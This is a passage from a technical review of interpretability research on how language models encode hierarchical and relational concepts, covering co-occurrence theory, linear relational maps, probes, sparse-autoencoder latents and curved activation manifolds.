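Results on held-out words show that the layout depends on what the words are, but not that the model learned "is a kind of". Words such as "whale", "harbour", "anchor" and "tide" appear in similar passages, so a vector fitted on some sea-related words would probably also give high scores to the rest. Tests with shuffled vectors and nonsense lists don't rule out this explanation, because they destroy topical links along with taxonomic ones.

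Nava and Wyart take up this possibility. Their derivation of the layout from word co-occurrence needs no mechanism dedicated to hierarchy.

They start from word2vec, the method behind the word vectors from 2013. For words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability that they appear near each other, and let P(i) and P(j) be their overall frequencies. They measure co-occurrence as

M(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

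The value of M for a pair of words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. To a good approximation, word2vec fits vectors so that their dot products match these values. A theory of M therefore also explains how the word vectors are arranged.

Nava and Wyart make two assumptions:

1. Apart from random variation, M(i, j) depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet.
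2. M is positive and falls as this distance grows.

On a sample of text from English Wikipedia, the average value of M fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

This gives 1.97 for a word paired with itself, 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for words two links apart and less than 0.05 beyond that.

Part of the layout follows from equal distances alone. "Bird" and "fish" are both one link from "animal", so the dot product of "animal" with bird − fish is 0.57 − 0.57 = 0. The two vectors are therefore at right angles, which is one of the right angles in Park and colleagues' theorem.

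### Splits from coarse to fine

The two theorems describe the axes along which the word vectors vary most. These axes come from the *eigenvectors* of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each word. Multiplying the table by this list scales every weight by the same number, the *eigenvalue*. The weights show where the words lie along an axis, and the eigenvalue shows how far they spread out along it.

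Suppose a tree has seven words. "Organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish". If "bird" has a weight of 1, "fish" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of 0, multiplying the table by these weights gives each word its M value with "bird" minus its M value with "fish". For "bird" this is 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and for "fish" it is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so it gets 0. The result is the original weights multiplied by 1.80, so they are an eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue 1.80.

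The first theorem shows that this cancellation works at every branching point of a symmetric tree. It needs only the first assumption, without the random variation. Each eigenvector can be chosen either to give the same weight to all words at the same depth, or to contrast the two sides of one branching point and give 0 to everything outside that branch.

The second theorem also assumes that M is positive and falling, and it orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has all positive weights. Among the contrasts, the main split in a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main split in a shorter one. In the organism tree, for example, contrasting only the words "plant" and "animal" gives 1.80, the same as contrasting "bird" and "fish". But the top split can also include the words below each side, which raises its eigenvalue to 2.71.

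| Eigenvalue | Pattern of weights |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words positive |
| 2.71 | "Plant", "flower" and "tree" against "animal", "bird" and "fish" |
| 1.80 | "Flower" against "tree" |
| 1.80 | "Bird" against "fish" |
| 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 | Contrasts between depths, some of them reversed between the plant and animal branches |

The broad division into plants and animals therefore comes before the finer ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013, 2019) developed an earlier theory of hierarchical representations for networks that learn to predict the properties of items. In their theory, too, different branching points give rise to different features. Nava and Wyart note that this theory concerns supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers, so it doesn't explain what happens when a system learns from raw text.

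We can also run the same tests on the organism tree as on the bleggs. This table uses plain averages as concept vectors, so the concept vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish".

| Test | Invented categories | Organism tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true parent | 0 (lant under blegg) | −0.04 (bird under animal) |
| Cosine with a wrong parent | −0.5 (lant under rube) | −0.56 (bird under plant) |
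| Score of a member left out of the fit, where 1 is full membership | 0 (lant on blegg) | 0.29 (bird on animal) |
| Score of a non-member on the same vector | 0 (a rube) | 0.02 (flower) |

The first two rows are almost the same for both, so the right angle and the random parent can't separate meaningless categories from ones with real statistical structure, but the left-out member can. "Bird" scores only 0.29 because two words make a poor sample of animals, though this is still about twelve times the score of "flower".

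### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart counted how often words appeared within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. They excluded words with no clearly preferred meaning, which left 11,735 words. They then calculated word2vec-style vectors directly from these counts instead of training word2vec.

They kept only one WordNet parent for each word. From the resulting tree, they sampled 15-word trees in which every word above the bottom level had two children. Only 21 words in the vocabulary could serve as the top of such a tree.

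For each sampled tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the real word vectors. They couldn't compare the eigenvectors one by one. Two splits with equal eigenvalues, such as flower–tree and bird–fish, can mix in any proportion without changing the geometry. They therefore compared the whole space spanned by the first k eigenvectors:

g(k) = (1/k) · ‖UᵀV‖²,

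where the columns of U and V are the first k eigenvectors from the data and from the theory, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide. For random spaces it averages k/15, so four eigenvectors would score about 0.27 by chance.

One baseline reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary, and the other shuffled vectors only among the 15 words of each tree. The second is stricter because it keeps the same vectors and all the similarities between them, and changes only which word has which vector. The word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors both scored above both baselines. For smaller trees of seven words, 144 words could serve as the top, and the trees under most of them also scored above the stricter baseline.

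The right angles that Park and colleagues found disappeared without whitening, but the coarse-to-fine order in Gemma remained. Whitening therefore can't be the whole explanation for Gemma's hierarchical pattern. The pattern was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test, with separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve. Parent and child-minus-parent were again nearly at right angles, and using a random parent moved the cosine well away from 0. As the bleggs show, the random-parent comparison adds little here. But when they also shuffled the vectors across all the words, the right angles disappeared too. The artificial vectors gave the same overall pattern as Gemma's, with more scatter.

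This shows that similarity falling with distance is enough to produce the layout, but not that Gemma acquired its layout this way. The artificial vectors contain WordNet's tree by construction, because the curve takes WordNet distances as input. The Wikipedia counts provide the link to real text, and the theorems cover word2vec, not the training of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Nava and Wyart list extending the theorems to transformers as an open problem. The theory also predicts slight departures from a right angle even without random variation, so in principle precise measurements could help distinguish it from Park and colleagues' account, which treats such departures as imperfections.

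### What is left of the hierarchy

After these controls, right angles and polytopes that come from complete word lists are weak evidence of a learned hierarchy. Three findings are stronger evidence. Concept vectors generalise to members that were not used to fit them, siblings have similar vectors, and the main axes of Gemma's output vocabulary follow WordNet's branches from coarse to fine. All three depend on which word has which vector, so they reflect something the model learned from text.

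The model may still have learned something less than the relation "is a kind of". In the organism tree, "bird" is two links from both its sibling "fish" and its grandparent "organism", so both pairs have an M value of 0.17. A single pair's similarity therefore can't distinguish the two relations, and the tree appears only in the pattern across many words.

Co-occurrence counts also don't reflect what a sentence asserts. "A whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish" raise the count for "whale" and "fish" by the same amount. The corpus from which Model A learned that whales are mammals could therefore give the same count for these two words as the corpus from which Model B learned that they are fish. A language model also processes the "not", so its unembedding vectors might reflect more than the counts. But co-occurrence alone could place the vectors for "whale" and "fish" close together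 even in a model that has learned that whales are mammals.

The model may use the layout even though it has a statistical origin. Language models learn nearly everything they know from the statistics of text, including grammar and arithmetic. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

Two models could have identical unembedding vectors, with "whale" grouped among the mammals in both. One model might infer that whales nurse their young from the fact that they are mammals, while the other has memorised it. Every test on those vectors would give the same result for both models, so finding out how each one reaches its answer requires an intervention.

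## Reading a concept's parent from the middle layers

That kind of test is possible in a model's middle layers. Later layers use the middle-layer activation for "whale", so changing it can change the model's answer. The middle layers also have activations for names that take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

### A relation as a linear map

Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a language model predicts "trumpet". Let s be the middle-layer activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", and let o be the last-layer activation from which the model makes this prediction. The layers in between compute a complicated function F that turns s into o. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether one linear map could replace F for every musician.

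They start from the *Jacobian* J of F, a table of how fast each number in o changes as each number in s changes. Close to some example musician s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

Averaging this approximation over eight examples gives a *linear relational embedding*,

R(s) = βWs + b,

where W is the average Jacobian and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The constant β is greater than 1 because the Jacobians understate how much o changes. The map comes from the model's own computation, so there is no separate classifier that could learn the relation by itself.

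Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a small open model. For almost half of them, the map matched the full model's next token for over 60% of new subjects. It failed badly on others. No linear method they tried exceeded 6% on the relation between a company and its CEO, although GPT-J itself named the right CEO for 69 companies.

They also gave GPT-J misleading prompts, for example telling it twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asking for the capital. GPT-J's top prediction was correct for 2% of these prompts, while the map, applied to the activation for the prompt's subject (here "England"), ranked the correct answer first for 54%. So a fact can be decoded from an activation even when the model's output contradicts it.

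### From the parent back to the child

To find a direction for "is in France", Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, run the map backwards. They take the activation o for "France", subtract b and multiply by an approximate inverse of W:

v(France) = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1.

If a city is in France, its activation should point roughly in this direction. The predicted country is the one whose direction has the highest dot product with the city's activation.

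The inverse W† keeps only the directions that strongly affect the map's output. Suppose W multiplies the first entry of an activation by 2 and the second by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (2, 0.1), where the 0.1 is noise. An exact inverse gives (1, 10), which is nearly all noise. A rank-1 inverse drops the second entry and gives (1, 0). For Llama2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the best rank was about 200.

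These directions classified 81% of test cases correctly, compared with 73% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard trained classifier, and 70% for averages of the activations of each country's cities. Chanin and colleagues also intervened on the model, for example by subtracting the France direction from the activation for "Paris" and adding the Germany direction. The model then rated the new answer above the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the SVM's directions and 55% for averages. Classification improved up to layer 19 of 32, but interventions worked best with directions from earlier layers.

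### A separate map for every level

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues apply this method to hierarchies in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They fit separate maps from cities to countries, from countries to regions such as Eastern Asia, and from regions to continents. They do the same for people, organisations, organisms and research topics, always with one parent per item. They test two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using eight examples per map and repeating each fit with five random samples.

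They split each tree at its top level. In the location domain, for example, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The inverted map can still produce a direction for Japan because it starts from the activation for the name "Japan". An SVM can't predict a label it has never seen, so they trained it on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage.

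The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. "Decoding" is the share of items whose parent the method identified, and "intervention" is the share of edits that made a new parent more probable than the old one.

| Domain | Decoding: maps | Decoding: SVM | Decoding: averages | Intervention: maps | Intervention: SVM | Intervention: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
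| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The maps beat both baselines in every column. The averages combine tasks of very different difficulty, since guessing a continent is much easier than guessing one of more than a hundred countries. Some names also contain the answer, such as The New York Times Company, whose top-level parent is "company". One edit changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but another failed to change LeBron James into a tennis player.

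Scores peaked when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues chose ranks equal to 4–5% of the available dimensions for the four models, and they conclude that hierarchy occupies a small subspace. But Chanin and colleagues found nearly the same best rank for a mixture of mostly non-hierarchical relations, so a rank of this size may be typical of the method rather than specific to hierarchy.

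### What a wrong link looks like

Applied to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the maps correctly placed "dolphin" under "Cetacea", the group that contains whales and dolphins, but placed "Cetacea" under "fish". This error matters more than one at the bottom of the hierarchy because it classifies every whale and dolphin as a fish. The maps also placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but still gave the next two links as Eastern Asia and Asia. Each link comes from its own map, and nothing makes the links consistent with each other.

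The dolphin error probably comes from how the activations were read rather than from Llama itself. Before fitting anything, Sakata and colleagues discarded every link that a model got wrong on a multiple-choice question, so Llama had presumably answered that Cetacea are mammals. Someone who saw only the recovered chain would attribute the error to the model.

The same filter would hide a real error in Model B, which treats whales as fish. The filter would mark the model's answer about whales wrong and drop the link before the test began. Filtering this way makes sense for studying how models encode knowledge, but an auditor would have to remove the filter and compare the maps with the model's answers.

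### Decoding transfers and interventions mostly fail

Sakata and colleagues also fitted maps in one domain and tested them in another. Decoding stayed fairly accurate for many pairs of domains. Interventions worked much less well across domains than within one, and for some pairs they almost never succeeded.

A direction can work for decoding a concept but not for intervening on it. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 for mammals and −1 for other animals, but later layers use only the first. A direction along the second entry would classify every animal correctly, but changing the activation along it would not change the model's answers. Maps from another domain may pick out directions like the second one. Consistent with this, the input directions that the maps respond to most strongly overlapped less between domains than within them.

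If animals and athletes shared a general "is a kind of" operation, it should have transferred better. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested what such maps do by fitting maps for 79 relations and applying each one to the subjects of all the others. The map from occupations to the gender people associate with them also worked on personal characteristics and university degrees, with scores around 0.65. On personal characteristics, it scored higher than the map fitted for that relation. When two relations had no property in common, their maps generally scored zero on each other's subjects.

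They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode specific relations. On this account, the map from cities to countries extracts a city's "country" property but does not represent the relation "is part of", which enters only through the researcher's choice of which pairs to fit.

Later evidence supports this. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) predicted, without using the relation itself, how well a relation's map would work. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", averaged the Jacobians of other subjects of the same type, and used the result to read the subject's activation. They then measured how highly this reading ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rankings correlated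 at 0.74 with how well the fitted maps worked. Capitals are easy to decode and fathers are hard, apparently because a country's activation already holds its capital in a form that is easy to read, while a person's activation seldom holds the father that way.

Some maps did well even though the answer ranked low. For example, a map from first names to genders did well because it has only two answers to choose from. The top levels of a hierarchy also have few possible parents, so a map could succeed there even if "mammal" is not prominent in the activation for "whale".

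### Weak interventions in Qwen3 14B

Qwen3 14B had the lowest or joint-lowest intervention scores of the four models in every domain. On the organisms that all four models answered correctly, decoding was right 80% of the time but only 12% of interventions succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that drive this model's predictions may not be linear.

Their results with a second prompt make this less likely. The main experiments asked multiple-choice questions. The second prompt was an unfinished sentence ending in "is a" or "is part of", for the model to complete. The table gives Qwen3 14B's intervention scores for both prompt formats.

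| Domain | Maps, multiple choice | Maps, plain sentence | Averages, plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Research topics | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Organisations | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Organisms | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The score for people nearly tripled when only the wording of the task changed. Averaging activations, which also gives a linear direction, beat the maps on locations and organisms. The low scores therefore depend at least partly on the prompt and on how the researchers estimated the directions.

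The Jacobian method also misses linear structure in other settings. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe directly on a model's answer probabilities and found linear relations that Jacobian-based maps had missed. When the question was whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, their probe almost exactly reproduced the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B but was less accurate for Gemma 2 2B. Results also varied with the layer and the phrasing of the question. The failure of a Jacobian-based map is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes a link nonlinearly.

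### Comparing the shapes of different hierarchies

The domains use different directions, but Sakata and colleagues argue that they have a similar shape. In plots, the parent directions clustered by branch, such as Asia and Africa, and separated by level within each branch. The separation by level is hard to interpret because each level has its own map, and the maps alone could cause it.

They compared the shapes with *persistent homology*, which doesn't require matching a particular country to a particular animal. It places a ball around every point and gradually enlarges the balls. As they grow, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and then fill in. The method records the radius at which each cluster or loop begins and ends. The *Wasserstein distance* between two such records measures how far the entries in one must move to match those in the other, so similar shapes have a small distance.

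The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from other text, including film reviews and programming questions. This fits the idea that the domains share an organisation, but the comparison is uneven because the hierarchical points had passed through an inverted low-rank map and all had length 1, while the nouns were activations taken directly from the model. Both differences affect the distances. A fairer baseline would process the nouns the same way or use maps fitted to a shuffled hierarchy.

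### Probing the relation between two words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave a model two words and tried to decode how they were related, rather than asking for a word's parent. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy (happy, joyful), antonymy (happy, sad), hypernymy (dog, animal) and its reverse, hyponymy (dog, beagle). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put all the pairs into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

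In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at the best layer recognised 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponym pairs, 75% of hypernym pairs and 74% of synonyms. Swapping the two words in a hypernym or hyponym pair should reverse the label if the probe has learned the direction of the hierarchy. Accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponym pairs after the swap. The activations therefore carry some information about which word is more general, but the probe also relies on cues that no longer work when the words are swapped.

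Diera and Scherp then looked for SAE latents that carry each relation. They selected the 256 of 32,768 latents with the largest weights in a probe and added them to the activations of unrelated pairs. For hypernymy, the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the relation rose by 69 percentage points. Removing the latents from real hypernym pairs changed the probe's prediction in only 35% of cases, which suggests that other latents carry the same information. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect.

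They measured these changes only on the probe and make no claim about the model's output. They chose the latents for their influence on the probe, so its response is unsurprising. The results show that a few hundred latents contain enough information to tell the relations apart, but not that Llama uses those latents when it reasons about dogs and animals.

### Recovering distances in WordNet

Another kind of probe recovers the whole tree at once. It learns a matrix B so that, for any two words with activations h(x) and h(y),

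|Bh(x) − Bh(y)|² ≈ the number of links between x and y.

*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) credits this design to Hewitt and Manning, who introduced it in 2019 for grammatical trees. The distance is squared because squared distances can exactly match the number of links between points in a tree if every link has its own axis. For example, with "mammal" at (0, 0), "whale" at (1, 0) and "bat" at (0, 1), the squared distance between "whale" and "bat" is 2, which is the number of links on the path between them through "mammal". Park and colleagues describe the same right-angled steps in the output layer.

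*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) describes probes trained to predict distances between words in WordNet's hypernym tree and each word's depth in that tree. Depth is needed because a distance, like an angle, doesn't show which word is the parent. The paper also describes probes trained on random trees, to check how much of a tree a probe can memorise. According to Nava and Wyart, Orhan and colleagues (2026) recovered WordNet distances from a language model's activations with a linear transformation.

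This design has trouble with concepts that have several parents. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), which uses a related probe, notes that distances in flat space can't accurately represent many-to-many relations. The design may therefore not accurately represent "whale" as a child of both "mammal" and "sea animal".

### The researcher supplies the hierarchy

Like the magnitude rule, all these methods need someone to provide the hierarchy, as pairs of words, levels of a taxonomy or distances in WordNet. They can confirm that a model's activations agree with that hierarchy, but they can't discover a different one.

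An auditor could test Models A and B by fitting a map on other animals and comparing its directions for "mammal" and "fish" with the activation for "whale". The auditor could then swap one direction for the other and check whether the model's stated category changes. But the classifier always chooses the best match from the list it receives, so if "fish" is missing, it will return some other parent with no sign of an error. If a model treats a white lie as a kind of politeness, an auditor who lists only "deception" and "honesty" will not discover this.

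*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) comes closer to discovering a hierarchy. The researchers taught language models a taxonomy through further training, then applied a standard clustering method to the activations for its entities without supplying any parents. For the small model OLMo 2 1B, clustering rebuilt the entire tree after this training but not before. The researchers chose the entities and knew the correct tree in advance, but the method derived the branches from the relative positions of the activations.

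## Relations held in the arrangement of many concepts

Clustering can rebuild a taxonomy because related entities have similar activations. But some relations link concepts whose activations are far apart. Boiling water corresponds to a thermometer reading of 100 °C, although one is a substance and the other a number. A model could encode this link by arranging the two groups in the same way, so that boiling water has the same position among the states of water as 100 °C has among the temperatures.

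### Matching patterns without a shared direction

A *second-order isomorphism* is a match between two patterns of relations, even if the items in them have nothing in common. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described this kind of match in 1970. They argued that the mind's representation of a square doesn't have to be square. It only has to resemble the representation of a rectangle more than that of something unrelated, such as a flash of green light.

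This small example has one:

| Water | Vector | Temperature | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| icy water | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 °C | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| warm water | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| boiling water | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The step from icy to warm water is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the step from 1 °C to 35 °C is (0, 0, 1, 0). These steps are at right angles, as are all the other matching steps, so no direction means "warmer" in both groups. But the angles between steps are the same within each group. The step from icy to warm has a cosine of 0 with the step from warm to boiling and 0.71 with the step from icy to boiling, and the matching temperature steps have the same two cosines.

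### Water words and thermometer readings

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for such matches in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their method has five steps and no trained parts.

1. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over 72 texts that express it, subtracted the average over 72 texts that don't, and rescaled the result to length 1. This is the concept's *steering vector*. Adding it to an activation should steer the output towards the concept.
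2. They subtracted one steering vector from another in the same domain to get a *move*, such as the move from icy water to boiling water. Anything the two concepts share cancels out.
3. Within each domain, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of moves.
4. They matched the moves by temperature, so that icy to boiling water went with 1 °C to 100 °C. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables of distances, which is 1 if both tables rank the pairs of moves in the same order.
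5. They shuffled which water word went with which temperature 5,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time.

With ranks, distances in the two domains need not be on the same scale, but Cowley and colleagues still assume that cosine similarity ranks concepts by how closely they are related. They base this assumption on *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, in which Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that cosine similarity can reflect distance along a curved arrangement of concepts.

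The water domain had 18 expressions, from "ice" and "snow" to "boiling water" and "steam", which gave 49 moves from colder to warmer. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words.

At layer 10, the correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for the shuffled pairings. Only 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.41. Matching moves had an average cosine of 0.07. Fahrenheit temperatures gave nearly the same results.

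The shuffled average is well above 0 because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other in any domain. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5, while moves that share no endpoint have a cosine of 0. Both domains contain this pattern, however the researchers pair the labels. The relevant baseline for 0.62 is therefore 0.31 rather than 0.

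Arrangement and direction are most clearly separate in the earliest layers. From layer 0 to layer 3, the average cosine between matching Celsius moves was within 0.02 of zero, but the correlation between the tables was already 0.56 to 0.62. Since this correlation appears before the model has done much processing, it may come largely from how people use these words, as in Nava and Wyart's account of co-occurrence.

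Many of the temperature vectors also failed a basic check of whether they could steer the model's output. When Cowley and colleagues added the Celsius vectors to Gemma's activations at layer 10, only 40% scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation at this layer was still significant after they removed the 20% of words with the weakest vectors.

### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues then tested three common metaphors. "Argument is war" pairs "attack" with "criticise" and "weapon" with "evidence". "Ideas are food" pairs "digest" with "comprehend", and "importance is size" pairs "tiny" with "negligible". The texts used each word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault.

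They also compared five professions, each with the same six roles. For example, a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. They repeated all the tests on two larger models, using the same texts. The table shows how often the match was significant.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 9 of 9 layers | 9 of 9 layers | 9 of 9 layers |
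| Importance is size | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Argument is war | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers | 4 of 4 layers |
| Ideas are food | 4 of 4 layers | 2 of 4 layers | 3 of 4 layers |
| Professions | 2 of 10 pairs | 2–3 of 10 pairs | 2 of 10 pairs |

At layer 10 in Gemma, the food result stopped being significant when the researchers removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors did not steer the model. The war result stayed significant at every layer when they removed the weakest 30% of pairs.

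Cowley and colleagues also compared the steering vectors themselves, instead of the moves they got by subtracting one vector from another. In Gemma, they still found the links for the temperature and size metaphors, but not for the war and food metaphors.

They suggest that the professions failed because their vectors are too close together. A role's vector was almost as similar to another profession's vectors as to those of its own. But the professions do share directions. The differences between matching roles, such as doctor to patient and lawyer to client, had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 at layer 10, and all ten pairs of professions exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings. Adding a fixed vector captures this kind of analogy, as with "king" and "queen".

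The metaphors also have weak shared directions. The cosines between their matching moves were only 0.07 to 0.25, but these too exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings at every layer. Cowley and colleagues' claim that shared directions alone cannot reveal these relations is therefore too strong for the metaphors, though it fits the early-layer temperature results better.

### No latents in common

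A feature inventory could still contain the link if "boiling water" and "100 °C" activated some of the same latents, such as one for very hot things. To check, the researchers ran the same texts through a layer-10 SAE with about 16,000 latents. For each concept, they listed the 20 latents whose average activation rose most in texts about it.

"Boiling water" shared none of these latents with "100 °C", and "steam" shared none with "105 °C". Some other pairs shared one latent, but it was always generic. For "ice", "hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet", the latent shared with the temperature was one for winter weather and clothing. For the six water phrases from "icy water" to "hot water", it was one for temperature variations and measurements.

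The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents on the two lists. Overlap averaged 0.016 for matching pairs and 0.012 for mismatched ones. Two lists of 20 with one latent in common score 1/39, or about 0.026, so even matching pairs shared less than one latent on average. Someone reading the lists could tell that many of these concepts relate to temperature, but not that boiling water belongs with 100 °C rather than 1 °C.

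This is the most direct evidence so far that a relation can be present in a model's activations and absent from a list of its features. It comes from one dictionary at one layer of one small model, and a shared latent could be missing from that dictionary or rank below the top 20. The water texts were also descriptive prose, while the temperature texts were short templates such as "The display has settled at 100 °C", so latents for numerals and units may have filled many of the 20 places. Subtraction removes such differences in style from the moves, but the lists of latents were not corrected for them. A fairer test would compare the latents that change between icy and boiling water with those that change between 1 °C and 100 °C.

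The dictionary may also contain the link in another form. Because an SAE approximately reconstructs the activations, running the same five steps on the reconstructions might recover the matching arrangement. Looking at co-activation might also reveal the link, since ordinary text often mentions boiling water and 100 °C together, whereas Cowley and colleagues deliberately kept them apart. The result is evidence against reading relations from shared latents, but it does not show that an SAE has lost those relations.

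### What the shuffled pairings leave open

The shuffles show that the chosen pairing is much better than a random one, but this could be because temperature and size are ordered scales. If a model arranges every ordered scale along a similar curve, any two scales will match when the researcher pairs them in order. Comparing water words with sizes, or importance with temperatures, would show whether the match is specific to related scales.

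The lists for war and food have no single order, but the words in each pair are both verbs, both nouns or both adjectives, with one exception in the war list. A model that separates actions from things in both domains would therefore fit the correct pairing better than most shuffles. Shuffling words only within each part of speech would be a stricter baseline.

The words may also match in tone, since "attack" and "criticise" are both hostile and active. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that three dimensions account for over 45% of the variance among their 32 axes of meaning in a small Llama model and over 33% in a large one. If the axes were perpendicular, three dimensions would account for only 9%. The most important dimension runs from positive to negative, as it does in people's ratings. A few general dimensions like this could give arguments and wars similar arrangements without any specific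 link between them.

The method also can't discover an analogy, because the researchers have to choose the pairs in advance. They say trying every possible pairing was beyond their computing budget. They did not test whether the models use the match. They suggest that it makes distant domains easy to compare through a simple mapping, but showing this would require tracing or changing the computation that makes the comparison.

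### Curved arrangements that models use

The best example of such a comparison comes from a narrow task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters along a curved *manifold*, a smooth shape such as a curve or surface within the activation space. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, then "twist" these manifolds. According to Cowley and colleagues, this aligns two distant manifolds so that the model can compare them.

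There is more evidence that models use arrangements within a single domain. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year. They showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shape of a curve in a model's activations affects its output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Both curves were loops with the days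 in order.

Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances between activations. The interventions are stronger evidence, because distances along any two loops that pass through the same days in the same order, with similar spacing, will be highly correlated.

The researchers moved an activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the days in between when they followed the curve, but probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they took the straight line. Outputs on the straight path were also 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curve, on average across days, months, letters and ages.

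They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. For days, the activations they found followed the curve (R² = 0.77) much better than a straight line did (R² = 0.42). So the order of the days in activation space affects how the model answers. Cowley and colleagues have not shown this kind of effect for the links between domains.

An inventory can break such a curve into pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, most of them active on only a stretch of it, whereas ideally a small fixed group of latents would rebuild the whole curve. For years, some latents represented the decade and others were active on years with the same last digit.

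To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues used the *Ising model*, borrowed from physics. It sets sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, then fits

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

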